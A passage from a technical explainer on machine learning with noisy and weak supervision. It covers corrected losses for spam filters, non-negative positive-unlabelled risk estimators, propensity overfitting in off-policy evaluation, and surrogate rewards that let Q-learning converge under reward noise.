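When the two flip rates are equal, both bounds have J√*n* in the denominator, so the same guarantee takes 1/J² times as much data. The table shows how many emails are enough to do each of two tasks with 95% probability. The first is to pick a filter with a true error below 5% from a list of 1,000 that includes a perfect one. The second is to fit a linear filter, with scores between −1 and 1, whose clean logistic risk is within 0.1 of the best in its class. The numbers for the second task come from the restated bound.

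| Flip rate on each side | J | 1/J² | List of 1,000 filters | Linear filter, logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 8,500 | 4,500 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 | 13,200 | 7,000 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 6.25 | 53,000 | 28,200 |
| 45% | 0.1 | 100 | 848,000 | 451,000 |

The absolute numbers are too pessimistic, as is usual for such bounds, but the growth is real and no better method avoids it. Suppose the designers must decide whether a single email is spam from several independent labels, with both answers equally likely beforehand. Majority vote is then the best rule. To be right about 95% of the time, it needs 3 labels at a flip rate of 10%, 15 at 30% and roughly 270 at 45%.

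Van Rooyen and Williamson prove a lower bound that holds for every learning algorithm, but it grows only as 1/J. They say they don't know whether their upper or lower bound is loose, but the majority vote suggests it is the lower one.

They also show that a fast rate of learning is possible despite noise. When the classes are perfectly separable and a finite class of filters contains the right one, the excess error under the 0–1 loss shrinks in proportion to 1/*n* rather than 1/√*n*. Minimising the corrected loss keeps that rate but multiplies the constant by ((1 + |*a* − *b*|)/J)².

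By the 1/J² count, labels with a 30% flip rate are a better buy than clean ones only if they cost less than 16% as much. Van Rooyen and Williamson propose a similar rule that ranks data sources by price times the squared maximum of the corrected loss.

The experiments Natarajan and colleagues ran in 2013 are consistent with this. On linearly separable artificial data, the corrected logistic loss reached 98.5% accuracy with 40% of the labels flipped in each class. Six small benchmark sets were harder. On a heart disease set of 270 patients, accuracy fell from 83.0% at flip rates of 20% to 57.0% at 40%, where always predicting the more common class would score about 56%. 1/J² is 25 at flip rates of 40%, so 270 noisy labels are worth about eleven clean ones. On the breast cancer set, the method did not beat always predicting the more common class (about 71%) at any noise level. The method was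 competitive with the alternatives of the time, but the data sets were too small to test what happens as *n* grows.

### When the corrected loss stays convex

The theorems so far assume that someone can find the minimiser. For the 0–1 loss, this may be infeasible even with a class as simple as filters that block an email only if it contains every word on some chosen list. Angluin and Laird showed that finding the list whose filter disagrees with the fewest labels in a given sample is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm for it exists unless P = NP. Convex losses are attractive because a minimisation algorithm can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't global.

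The condition given earlier, that the ordinary loss has the same second derivative under both labels, preserves convexity because the second derivative of the corrected loss for a "spam" label is then

[(1 − *b*)·ℓ″ − *a*·ℓ″]/(1 − *a* − *b*) = ℓ″,

which is exactly what it was before. The squared loss and the Huber loss qualify, as well as the logistic loss. Van Rooyen and Williamson generalise the condition to many classes and to other kinds of corruption, such as missing labels. Their result covers losses made of a convex part that ignores the label and a part that is linear in the prediction. Correction changes only the linear part.

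The hinge loss does not stay convex after correction. At *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.1, its corrected version for a "spam" label has slope −1.29 for scores below −1, −1.57 between −1 and 1, and −0.29 above 1. The slope of a convex function never decreases, but this one drops from −1.29 to −1.57 at a score of −1.

The expected corrected hinge loss equals the clean hinge risk, which is convex in the weights. Uniform convergence keeps the non-convex sample average within some small distance *d* of this convex function. Natarajan and colleagues therefore replace the sample average with the largest convex function that lies nowhere above it. That function is never more than 2*d* below the sample average, so at its minimiser the sample average is within 2*d* of its lowest value. However, computing this function is hard when there are many weights.

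A more practical option is to process the emails one at a time and correct the gradient instead of the loss. Each step is then right on average, and the analysis requires only the expected loss to be convex. For linear filters of bounded weight, the expected average excess loss over *n* emails is at most L_c·WX/√*n*, and this bound also covers the hinge loss. Natarajan and colleagues' other method, which reweights the two kinds of error, does not have this problem.

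### From a convex loss to classification errors

A low logistic risk is useful to the designers only if it leads to few misclassified emails. *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006) gives the condition for this by considering one kind of email at a time. Let η be the probability that an email of that kind is spam. The loss is classification-calibrated if, for every η other than ½, the lowest expected loss achievable with a score of zero or the wrong sign is strictly higher than the lowest achievable with any score.

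A convex loss is calibrated exactly when it has a negative slope at zero. The exponential loss e^(−*t*) meets this condition. Its lowest expected value is 2√(η(1 − η)), which is 0.917 at η = 0.7, while the lowest expected loss on the wrong side is 1, at a score of 0. The loss max(0, −*t*), which penalises a wrong sign but requires no margin, is not calibrated because it has a kink at zero. A score of 0 has zero loss under both labels, so a filter that gives every email a score of 0 minimises the risk without learning anything.

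Calibration guarantees that a function ψ linking the two excess risks exists, and Bartlett and colleagues show how to compute the best one. For the hinge loss, ψ(θ) = θ, so an excess hinge risk of 0.02 means an excess classification error of at most 0.02. For the exponential loss, ψ(θ) = 1 − √(1 − θ²), so an excess exponential risk of 0.02 allows an excess classification error of up to 0.20. Some distributions come arbitrarily close to this bound, so a better proof could not lower it.

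Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, proves that a square-root relation of this kind holds for smooth losses in general, under mild assumptions. The surrogate bound shrinks as 1/(J√*n*), so the bound on classification error shrinks only as the square root of that, and halving the classification bound takes sixteen times as many emails. *Linear-Core Surrogates* (2026) develops smooth losses that get a linear rate instead.

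Zhong's bound is also tighter when the data are clear-cut. If every email's spam probability is at least 0.2 away from ½, the bound at an excess exponential risk of 0.02 drops from 0.20 to about 0.10. As that excess risk falls further, the bound falls in proportion.

In the noisy problem, the ordinary loss rather than the corrected one has to be calibrated, because the correction already recovers the clean risk of the ordinary loss. ψ then relates that clean risk to the true risk.

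### When the class is restricted

Bartlett and colleagues compare each filter with the best of all possible functions, but real training searches a smaller class. *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses* (2024) points out that their kind of consistency gives no information about this restricted case.

A small example with perfect labels shows how badly things can go. The filter's score is a single weight *w* times the number of exclamation marks in an email, and it blocks emails with positive scores. Three quarters of the mail is spam with one exclamation mark, and one quarter is legitimate with ten. Any positive *w* blocks everything, for an error of 25%. Any negative *w* delivers everything, for an error of 75%. The expected hinge loss is

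0.75·max(0, 1 − *w*) + 0.25·max(0, 1 + 10*w*),

and its minimum is at *w* = −0.1, so the calibrated loss selects the worse filter. Every other convex calibrated loss that has a minimum here does the same, because the legitimate emails have ten times the influence on the slope at *w* = 0 and outweigh the spam. Unlimited data would not help. Adding an intercept to the score would, since a threshold between one and ten exclamation marks separates the classes.

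H-consistency, where H stands for the class of predictors (the hypothesis class), is the property that calibration lacks here: as the surrogate risk approaches the lowest in the class, so does the classification error. An H-consistency bound makes this quantitative, and Zhong derives such bounds for linear models and for neural networks with one hidden layer. They have the form

excess error + gap₀₁ ≤ Γ(excess surrogate risk + gapₛ),

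where both excesses are relative to the best filter in the class and Γ is an increasing function that depends on the loss and the class. For the hinge loss and linear filters whose intercept is at most B in size, Γ divides by B if B is below 1 and otherwise changes nothing. Limiting the intercept to 0.5 therefore doubles the bound.

Because of the two "minimizability gaps", the bound can allow excess error even when the surrogate risk is minimised. Each gap is the lowest risk that a single filter in the class can achieve, minus the lowest average loss achievable by choosing a different filter from the class for each email. In the exclamation-mark example, either kind of email on its own could have a loss of 0, so the gaps equal the lowest risks in the class, 0.825 for the hinge loss and 0.25 for the 0–1 loss. With Γ(*x*) = *x*, the bound allows the hinge minimiser an excess error of up to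 0.575, and its actual excess error is 0.5.

These bounds are more informative than calibration alone, but they guarantee that minimising the surrogate finds the best filter in a restricted class only when the surrogate's gap vanishes. Zhong says we cannot hope to estimate or minimise this gap. It depends on the class and the distribution, and collecting more emails does not change it.

Natarajan and colleagues deal with the restriction by letting the class grow with the sample. If it grows slowly enough for L_c·Rad(F) to keep shrinking, but can eventually approximate any function, both the estimation error and the approximation error go to zero. With a calibrated loss and the correct noise rates, the classification error then approaches the lowest that any filter could achieve, even though the designers never see a clean label.

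## Why can an unbiased empirical risk still produce a bad predictor?

An unbiased estimate can still fall far below the true risk on a particular sample, and training favours filters whose risk is underestimated. Uniform convergence rules out such large underestimates for sufficiently simple classes, but many deep networks are flexible enough to memorise their training data.

### Risk estimates below zero

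Suppose the designers have some emails that users reported as spam and a much larger pile of unlabelled emails. This is positive-unlabelled learning. Let π be the share of spam in all mail, which the method takes as known. The risk is

R = π·E_spam[L₊] + (1 − π)·E_legitimate[L₋].

The designers have no sample of legitimate mail for the last term. But the average of L₋ over all mail equals π·E_spam[L₋] + (1 − π)·E_legitimate[L₋], so they can solve for the missing term. Replacing expectations with sample averages gives the unbiased estimator

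R̂ = π·mean_reported(L₊) + [mean_unlabelled(L₋) − π·mean_reported(L₋)].

The bracket estimates a quantity that cannot be negative, but the estimate can be. Take π = 0.4, the 0–1 loss, and a network that memorises the data by blocking every reported email and delivering every unlabelled one. Its estimated risk is 0 + [0 − 0.4] = −0.4. A perfect filter blocks the 40% of unlabelled emails that are spam, so its estimated risk is 0 + [0.4 − 0.4] = 0. Minimising the estimated risk therefore favours the memorising network, even though it delivers all the spam that nobody reported. With the logistic loss, the estimate has no lower bound, because the network can keep increasing the subtracted term by raising its scores on reported spam.

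Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, trained a small network to tell even from odd handwritten digits, using 100 labelled even digits and 59,900 unlabelled ones. The training risk kept falling and went negative. The test risk was at first lower than that of a network trained on 100 even and 50 odd labelled digits, but ended higher. A linear model did not have this problem.

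The remedy replaces the bracket with max(0, bracket). When the bracket is negative on a small batch of examples, the training algorithm also takes a step that raises it. This step matters because clipping alone would give the memoriser and the perfect filter above the same score of 0.

The clipped estimator is biased upwards, since it is never below the unbiased one and sometimes above it. It is still consistent for any fixed filter. For losses between 0 and 1, if the true value of the bracket is at least *m*, the probability that clipping changes anything is at most

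exp(−2*m*² / (π²/n_reported + 1/n_unlabelled)).

With π = 0.4, *m* = 0.05 and 10,000 unlabelled emails, this is about 5% for 100 reported emails and less than one in 100 million for 1,000. The bias shrinks at the same exponential rate.

Kiryo and colleagues also bound the excess risk of the trained predictor. Their bound has the same Rademacher terms as the one for the unbiased estimator, but with constants twice as large, which they attribute to the proof technique. The theory therefore shows that any harm from clipping disappears as the sample grows, but the evidence that clipping helps flexible networks is experimental. On four data sets with 1,000 labelled positives each, the unbiased estimator overfitted every time and the clipped one did not.

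They also ran the method with values of π between 80% and 120% of the true one. Underestimates did more harm than overestimates, and on the image set CIFAR-10 the 20% overestimate gave the best result. They attribute this to a larger π moving the clipped estimator further from the unbiased one, which was overfitting badly.

*Collective Loss Function for Positive and Unlabeled Learning* (2020) argues that both estimators penalise mistakes on negative examples too little. The approach is still a common starting point, though. For example, *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) derives a new non-negative estimator for data in which one class is rare.

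### Learning from two unlabelled piles

The designers don't even need reported spam if they have two piles of mail with different known shares of spam, θ and θ′. Solving for the two classes gives

spam part = π·[(1 − θ′)·mean₁(L₊) − (1 − θ)·mean₂(L₊)] / (θ − θ′),

legitimate part = (1 − π)·[θ·mean₂(L₋) − θ′·mean₁(L₋)] / (θ − θ′).

The difference θ − θ′ plays the role that J plays for noisy labels. Both parts now contain a subtraction, so both can go negative. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Overfitting in Supervised Classification from Two Unlabeled Datasets*, pass each part through a function that leaves positive values alone and makes negative ones non-negative. The options are clipping at zero, taking the absolute value, and a "leaky" version that charges a penalty proportional to the shortfall. All three are biased but consistent. The table shows accuracy (in %) at the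 end of training, for even against odd digits on MNIST and vehicles against animals on CIFAR-10:

| Model and data | Shares θ, θ′ | Piles used as labels | Unbiased | Clipped | Absolute | Leaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, MNIST | 0.6, 0.4 | 84.6 | 87.2 | 87.1 | 87.3 | 87.3 |
| Network, MNIST | 0.8, 0.2 | 80.6 | 78.0 | 95.2 | 95.2 | 95.2 |
| Network, MNIST | 0.6, 0.4 | 59.9 | 53.3 | 88.1 | 78.5 | 90.3 |
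| Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.8, 0.2 | 74.3 | 76.1 | 84.5 | 84.4 | 84.5 |
| Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.6, 0.4 | 57.1 | 57.3 | 76.8 | 71.5 | 78.3 |

For the linear model the correction makes no difference. For the MNIST network at 0.6 and 0.4, the unbiased estimator does worse than simply treating the piles as labels. That network reached about 91% accuracy before falling to 53%. Stopping early would have avoided the drop, but the designers would have needed a way to know when to stop. Dropout and weight decay, two standard defences against overfitting, did not prevent it. Lu and colleagues conjecture that the negative risk causes the overfitting. Their plots show only that the two tend to occur together, but removing the negative values improves performance, which supports the conjecture.

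### Policies that seek or avoid the logged actions

Subtraction isn't the only way for an unbiased estimate to go wrong. A news site keeps a log of which article it showed each reader and how the reader responded. The log contains no feedback on the articles it didn't show. To estimate how a new policy would have done, the site can weight each logged loss:

estimate = (1/*n*)·Σ *w*ᵢ·lossᵢ, where *w*ᵢ = (new policy's probability of the logged action) / (old policy's probability of it).

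A new policy's risk can be estimated from an old policy's logs by weighting each logged loss by the new policy's probability of choosing that action, divided by the old policy's probability. An action that the new policy would choose twice as often counts double. The estimate is unbiased as long as the old policy gave every action some chance of being chosen. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2015) warns that the variance has no upper limit, because the old policy's probability can be close to zero. Capping the weights reduces the variance but adds bias.

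Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, identify a further problem. In a small example that illustrates it, a site showed each of 100 readers one of two articles, chosen by coin toss. The loss is −2 if the article suits the reader and −1 if it does not, and half the readers got the article that suits them. Each reader is different, so a flexible policy can treat each one separately.

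| Policy | True average loss | Unbiased estimate | Self-normalised estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show each reader the article that suits them | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Repeat every logged choice | −1.5 | −3 | −1.5 |
| Reverse every logged choice | −1.5 | 0 | undefined |

Minimising the unbiased estimate selects the policy that repeats the log, whose estimated loss is lower than any policy could achieve. Adding 2 to every loss does not change which policy is best, but the unbiased estimates become 0, 1 and 0. The policy that reverses the log now has the same estimate as the best one, because the log contains no losses for its actions and all its weights are therefore zero.

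Swaminathan and Joachims call this propensity overfitting, because the old policy's probabilities are known as propensities. For any fixed policy, the weights average 1 in expectation, but in this log they average 2 for the policy that repeats the logged actions and 0 for the policy that reverses them. Training can therefore lower the estimate by favoring the logged actions when losses are negative and avoiding them when losses are positive. The distortion grows with the number of actions. In their example with *k* equally likely actions, a policy that copies the log gets an estimate of −*k* or lower, even though the best true risk is −2.

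Self-normalisation divides the estimate by the average weight. This gives a weighted average of the observed losses, so the estimate stays within their range, and adding a constant to every loss adds the same constant to the estimate. The ratio is biased in small samples but consistent for a fixed policy, because the numerator converges to the true risk and the denominator to 1. On several multi-label classification problems, Swaminathan and Joachims found that the self-normalised estimator consistently beat the unbiased one. It can still overfit in the ordinary way, since a policy that chooses the logged action on only one record, with a loss of −2, gets a perfect score.

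Unbiasedness also depends on the old policy having covered every action. In *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024), the new policy can place probability outside the range of actions in the log. The average weight then falls below 1, and dividing by this average makes the new policy look better the further it moves from the data.

*Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) favours an additive control variate instead, which subtracts a multiple of (average weight − 1) from the estimate. Because (average weight − 1) has an expected value of zero, the estimate stays unbiased if the multiple is fixed in advance. In the table's example, a multiple of −1.5 gives −2, −1.5 and −1.5, the true values for all three policies.

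*Offline Contextual Bandits with Overparameterized Models* (2020) notes that Swaminathan and Joachims illustrated propensity overfitting but did not formally define it. The paper instead defines a "bandit error" that measures, for any algorithm, the gap between learning from logs and supervised learning.

### Error rates that vary from email to email

In both problems so far, the estimator was unbiased, but the training procedure exploited its fluctuations. If the error rates vary with the input, however, a correction based on one confusion matrix is biased.

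Suppose half of all spam is plain text and half is images. Labellers miss 10% of the text spam and 50% of the image spam, and they never mislabel legitimate mail. The corrected loss uses a false-negative rate *a* of 0.3, which is correct on average. A filter that blocks only the text spam and one that blocks only the image spam each miss half of all spam, so both have a true loss of 0.5 on spam. But the corrected loss on spam averages 0.21 for the text filter and 0.79 for the image filter. The errors in the rate cancel over all spam, but not over the part that a particular filter blocks.

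Using a separate matrix for each kind of email would remove the bias, but noisy labels alone are not enough to identify even one matrix.

Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, bound the damage. Let ρ be an upper limit, below 1, on the sum of the two error rates for any email. If the designers minimise the ordinary 0–1 loss on the noisy labels, then with high probability

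excess clean risk ≤ 3ρ + 4·G(*n*),

where G(*n*) is the uniform-convergence gap and shrinks to zero. The 3ρ does not shrink. (The constant could be 2, because a flipped label changes the 0–1 loss by at most 1 and labels flip with probability at most ρ.) For the worst case, Im and Grigas also prove a lower bound for every learning method, proportional to the average noise rate. It holds even if the data contain anchor points. They conclude that learning from noisy labels alone is impossible without some clean labels or strong assumptions.

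Variation in the error rates between emails is harmless if the two rates are equal for each email and always below one half. The most common label for each email is then still the right one, however much the rates vary.

### When ignoring the noise is nearly optimal

If no correction can remove the constant term, the designers might as well leave the labels alone. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise: Ignorance Is Bliss*, make this argument precise with a quantity they call relative signal strength. Let η be the probability that a given email is spam and η̃ the probability that labellers mark it "spam". The relative signal strength is

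(η̃ − ½) / (η − ½), or 0 if this is negative.

It measures how much of the more likely class's lead remains in the labels. If both error rates equal *a* for every email, it is 1 − 2*a*, which is J. It is 0 for the earlier messages that were spam 60% of the time but labelled "spam" only 46% of the time. With more than two classes, we divide the top label's lead over each rival by the top true class's lead over that rival, and take the smallest ratio. If the true class is certain and receives 0.6 of the labels, while the other two classes receive 0.3 and 0.1, the smallest ratio is (0.6 − 0.3)/1 = 0.3.

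Suppose the relative signal strength exceeds κ on all but a share ε of inputs, and there are K classes. In the worst case, every learning method has an expected excess risk of at least

((K − 1)/K)·ε + a term of order (1/κ)·√(1/*n*).

Minimising the 0–1 loss on the noisy labels, with no correction, achieves at most

ε + a term of order (1/κ)·√(V/*n*), up to logarithmic factors,

where V measures the flexibility of the class and the class must contain the best classifier for the noisy labels. The proof of the upper bound is short. Where the signal is stronger than κ, the clean excess risk is at most 1/κ times the noisy excess risk, and elsewhere it is at most 1.

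The lower bound applies to a learner who knows nothing about the noise except ε and κ. Designers who know that *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.1 for all mail can still recover the right decision on the 60% messages. The result is therefore a reason to doubt label corrections built on guessed matrices, but not those built on known ones.

Zhu and colleagues also work out when a method can ignore label noise without losing accuracy in the limit. If each input's true class is certain, the correct label only has to be the most common one observed at that input. If the method has to work for every possible distribution of true classes, the noise must be symmetric, with all wrong labels equally likely.

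They tested the approach on CIFAR-N, a version of the CIFAR images with real human labelling errors, by fitting a logistic regression to the noisy labels using image features from DINOv2, a network pretrained without labels. On CIFAR-100N it reached 83.2% accuracy, against 73.8% for the best of the four leading methods compared. On CIFAR-10N it reached about 98.7% on four of the five sets of labels, against 97.4% to 97.7%. It did worse only on the noisiest set, where 40% of the labels are wrong, reaching 95.7% against 96.3%. Zhu and colleagues estimate that the wrong class is the most likely label for at most 4% of those images.

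The comparison shows that a simple classifier on good features can tolerate many human labelling errors, but it does not isolate the effect of ignoring noise, because the pretrained features themselves raise accuracy. A ResNet-50 trained end to end on the noisy labels still overfitted, as expected from the memorisation problem.

### Giving up unbiasedness from the start

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified and Stable Risk Minimization Framework for Weakly Supervised Learning*, do not repair an unbiased estimator. They build a stable objective directly, and it covers positive-unlabelled data, unlabelled piles and several other kinds of partial labelling. It relies on three assumptions:

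- the loss is symmetric, with its constant scaled to 1;
- the input determines the true class completely;
- the designers know the share of each class in each group of data.

Take a pile that is 80% spam. A perfect filter blocks exactly 80% of it, so its average L₊ is 0.2 and its average L₋ is 0.8. The objective penalises any departure from these targets. With θₛ as the share of spam in group *s* and *p*ₛ as the weight of the group, it is

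Σₛ *p*ₛ·( |meanₛ(L₊) − (1 − θₛ)| + |meanₛ(L₋) − θₛ| ).

This objective can't go below zero, so extreme overfitting can no longer push it down without limit. But a flexible network can reach zero on a finite sample by blocking any 80% of the pile, whether or not those emails are spam. Finding the right filter still requires a limit on the network's complexity. The targets may also be wrong if some emails are ambiguous. For example, if the emails in a pile are indistinguishable and each has a 0.6 probability of being spam, the best filter blocks all of them, but the target would be 60%.

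For a loss with slope at most L and values at most M, Zhang and colleagues state that with probability at least 1 − δ

excess risk ≤ 2√2·Σₛ *p*ₛ·Σ_y (2L·Rad(F_y) + M·√(ln(2/δ)/*n*ₛ)),

where *n*ₛ is the size of group *s* and F_y is the class of functions that score label *y*. As printed, this cannot hold for the true risk in every case. If two piles are both half spam, the right-hand side goes to zero as they grow, yet they contain no information about which emails are spam. A bound on the new objective is plausible, but turning it into a bound on classification errors brings back a factor of 1/|θ − θ′|. Their separate analysis of two unlabelled piles does contain this factor, and in their experiments accuracy falls towards 50% as the shares approach each other. They also prove that wrong class shares add a bias to the objective proportional to the error in the shares, without the magnification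 that comes from inverting a matrix.

The measured gains are uneven. With positive and unlabelled data, the method scored 91.0% on photographs of house numbers, against 87.0% for the clipped estimator of Kiryo and colleagues. Its advantage was less than one point on MNIST, and it had none on CIFAR-10. With two unlabelled sets of MNIST digits, it scored 92.8% when the positive shares were 0.2 and 0.6, against 81.3% for the better of two corrected estimators. When the shares were 0.4 and 0.6, it did worse, scoring 84.3% against 86.7%.

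Zhang and colleagues also removed the absolute values, and accuracy dropped to about 50%. They take this as evidence that the absolute values are essential. But with a symmetric loss, chance performance is expected, because without the absolute values the two terms for each group cancel exactly and leave nothing to optimise.

The method was no more accurate than existing methods when labels listed several candidate classes or named one class an image did not belong to. With candidate lists, its predicted probabilities were also much less reliable. They differed from the observed accuracy by an average of 36 percentage points, compared with about one point for the two best alternatives.

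## Why does Q-learning with an unbiased surrogate reward find the optimal policy?

The memorising classifier beat a perfect spam filter because it could fit the errors in one fixed set of labels. In its simplest form, Q-learning stores a table with one number for each pair of a state and an action, and it keeps collecting new rewards for every pair. The errors are redrawn each time, so they average out within each entry. Wang and colleagues prove that Q-learning finds the optimal policy from noisy rewards if it learns from their surrogate reward instead of the observed one.

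### The surrogate reward

Suppose the true reward is always either r₊ or r₋, with r₊ the higher, and *a* and *b* are the false-negative and false-positive rates. As in the formula for the corrected loss, the surrogate reward is r̂₊ for an observed high reward and r̂₋ for an observed low one, where

r̂₊ = [(1 − *b*)·r₊ − *a*·r₋] / (1 − *a* − *b*),

r̂₋ = [(1 − *a*)·r₋ − *b*·r₊] / (1 − *a* − *b*).

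In CartPole, where the only errors are +1 rewards observed as −1, *b* = 0. At *a* = 0.7, the surrogate reward is 5.67 for an observed +1 and −1 for an observed −1. When the true reward is +1, the surrogate reward averages 0.3 × 5.67 − 0.7 = 1, which equals the true reward.

With M possible rewards, let R be the column of true values and R̂ the column of surrogate values. As with labels, the surrogate is unbiased if C·R̂ = R, so

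R̂ = C⁻¹R,

which requires C to be invertible.

### The proof

When the learner takes action *u* in state *s*, receives the surrogate reward r̂ and arrives in state *s′*, Q-learning makes the update

Q(*s*, *u*) ← (1 − λ)·Q(*s*, *u*) + λ·[ r̂ + γ·max_v Q(*s′*, *v*) ].

Here λ is a step size between 0 and 1, and *v* ranges over the actions available in *s′*. The bracket is an estimate of the return from a single step of experience, made of the reward just received and the discounted value of the best next action. The optimal Q-function Q\* satisfies the Bellman equation,

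Q\*(*s*, *u*) = E[ r + γ·max_v Q\*(*s′*, *v*) ],

in which r is the true reward.

Let Δ = Q − Q\* be the error in the table. Subtracting Q\*(*s*, *u*) from both sides of the update gives a recursion for the error:

new Δ(*s*, *u*) = (1 − λ)·Δ(*s*, *u*) + λ·F, with F = r̂ + γ·max_v Q(*s′*, *v*) − Q\*(*s*, *u*).

Now replace Q\*(*s*, *u*) with the right-hand side of the Bellman equation and take the average:

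E[F] = E[r̂] − E[r] + γ·E[ max_v Q(*s′*, *v*) − max_v Q\*(*s′*, *v*) ].

The first two terms cancel because the surrogate reward is unbiased, leaving the same expression as in the proof for clean rewards. The maxima of two functions cannot differ by more than the largest difference between the functions, so |E[F]| ≤ γ·D, where D is the largest error anywhere in the table. Since γ is below 1, each update on average pulls an entry's error towards a value smaller than D, a property called contraction.

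The proof also needs a bound on the variance of F. The surrogate reward takes only finitely many values, so it is bounded, and the variance of F is at most a constant times (1 + D²). To complete the proof, Wang and colleagues use a stochastic approximation lemma from Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh (1993) and Tsitsiklis (1994). Under contraction and this variance bound, Δ converges to zero with probability 1 if the step sizes for each pair add up to infinity and their squares have a finite sum. Step sizes of 1, ½, ⅓ and so on for successive visits to a pair meet both conditions. The infinite sum lets an entry move away from any wrong starting value, and the finite sum of squares makes the effect of the noise vanish.

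Once the table is right, the policy that picks the action with the highest entry in each state is optimal. The theorem relies on the following assumptions:

- there are finitely many states and actions, and each pair has its own table entry;
- the discount γ is below 1;
- there are finitely many possible rewards;
- the learner knows C, and C is invertible;
- each observed reward is a fresh draw from C, whatever happened before;
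- the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often.

The condition on the step sizes implies the last assumption, because finitely many visits to a pair give finitely many steps, which cannot add up to infinity. A program that soon settles on one action therefore loses the guarantee, even with a perfect correction. The fifth assumption excludes persistent errors, but C can differ between states. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues allow each state its own matrix, and the proof still works because the surrogate reward is unbiased in each state.

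If the learner uses a wrong matrix, Q-learning still converges, but to the optimum for a distorted reward. When the average surrogate reward is off by at most *d* for every state-action pair, the resulting policy's regret is at most 2*d*/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 per step can lead to a regret of up to 2.

The theorem describes the limit, and noise can still mislead the learner before then. The update takes a maximum over table entries, and the maximum of noisy estimates is too high on average. If two actions are both worth 0 and their entries have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ, the larger entry averages 0.56σ. This bias disappears as the errors shrink, but a high-variance surrogate reward makes it last longer.

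### Policy gradients and nonlinear uses of reward

Many modern algorithms have no Q-table and adjust the policy's parameters directly. The basic policy-gradient estimate from one episode is

Σₜ ∇log *p*(*u*ₜ | *s*ₜ)·Gₜ, with Gₜ = r̂ₜ + γ·r̂ₜ₊₁ + γ²·r̂ₜ₊₂ + …,

where *p*(*u* | *s*) is the policy's probability of action *u* in state *s*. Each action thus becomes more likely in proportion to the return that followed it. Hold the states, actions and true rewards of the episode fixed, and average over the errors in the rewards. Each r̂ averages to the true r, and since Gₜ is a weighted sum, it averages to the true return. The expected gradient is therefore exactly what it would be with clean rewards. The argument needs the policy to ignore the observed rewards during the episode. Otherwise an error could change the later actions, and holding them fixed would no longer leave the errors with their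 original probabilities.

An unbiased gradient gives a weaker guarantee than the Q-learning theorem, because following even the exact gradient may lead to a policy that is only locally optimal.

Both arguments work because the reward enters linearly, and they fail for algorithms that use it in other ways. Take rewards of 0 and 1 with *a* = *b* = 0.3, which gives surrogate values of −0.75 and 1.75:

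- An algorithm that penalises variability uses squared rewards. When the true reward is always 1, the squared surrogate averages 2.31.
- Clipping the surrogate reward to the range from 0 to 1 simply restores the noisy reward.
- An algorithm that samples ten actions and keeps the best will, if all ten are worth 0, see a surrogate reward of 1.75 on at least one of them 97% of the time.

Dividing rewards by their standard deviation is also nonlinear, and *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) points out that standardising rewards this way cancels a linear correction.

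### When the noise needs correcting

With two possible rewards, the noisy reward averages

J·r + (*b*·r₊ + *a*·r₋),

where r is the true reward. This is an affine function of r, meaning a multiple of it plus a constant. *Policy Learning Using Weak Supervision* derives the formula and proves that such a change leaves the optimal policy alone when J is positive. If the constant is *c*, every policy collects an extra *c* + γ*c* + γ²*c* + …, or *c*/(1 − γ), from every state. At γ = 0.9 this adds 10*c* to every Q-value and changes no comparison between actions. In such a task the designers could skip the correction and still reach the right policy.

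The proof sums over infinitely many steps, so it applies only if the task never ends. When episodes can end, a policy collects the constant only while the episode lasts, so the noise changes the return of long episodes more than that of short ones. In CartPole, the noisy reward averages (1 − *a*) − *a* = 1 − 2*a* per step. At *a* = 0.3 this is 0.4, and balancing the pole for longer is still better. At *a* = 0.7 it is −0.4. Balancing for 200 steps then earns −80 without discounting, while dropping the pole after ten steps earns −4, so the best policy under the noisy reward is to fail as fast as possible. The surrogate reward averages +1 per step at both values of *a*.

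*The Distributional Reward Critic Architecture for Perturbed-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhu and Perrault, 2024) adds a condition on signs when it lists what an earlier method for noisy rewards requires. The average noisy reward must be an increasing affine function of the true reward and must also have the same sign. These conditions are enough for CartPole, where there is only one true reward, but not in general. Suppose the possible rewards are 1 and 3, and each is swapped for the other with probability 0.3 (*a* = *b* = 0.3). One option gives a reward of 3 and ends the episode, while another gives a reward of 1 twice and then ends it. The first option is better, with a total true reward of 3 instead of 2. The noisy rewards average 2.4 for a true reward of 3 and 1.6 for a true reward of 1. Both averages have the correct sign, but the second option now has the higher total, 3.2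 instead of 2.4.

The bonus for long episodes can also make a learner look robust. Chen and colleagues report scores for simulated robots trained on rewards that were pure noise. Hopper, a one-legged robot, scored 1,089.7, against 1,844.2 with clean rewards, and Walker2d, a two-legged one, scored 756.7 against 1,286.6. For both robots, a fall ends the episode, and the noise had a positive average, so they collected more reward on average by staying upright. HalfCheetah's episodes always run to the time limit, and its score fell from 1,948.5 to −365.6.

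With three or more possible rewards, noise can reverse their order, and then even a task that never ends needs the correction. Let the true rewards be 0, 1 and 2, with these probabilities:

| True reward | Seen as 0 | Seen as 1 | Seen as 2 | Noisy average | Surrogate value when seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1.33 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 3.33 |

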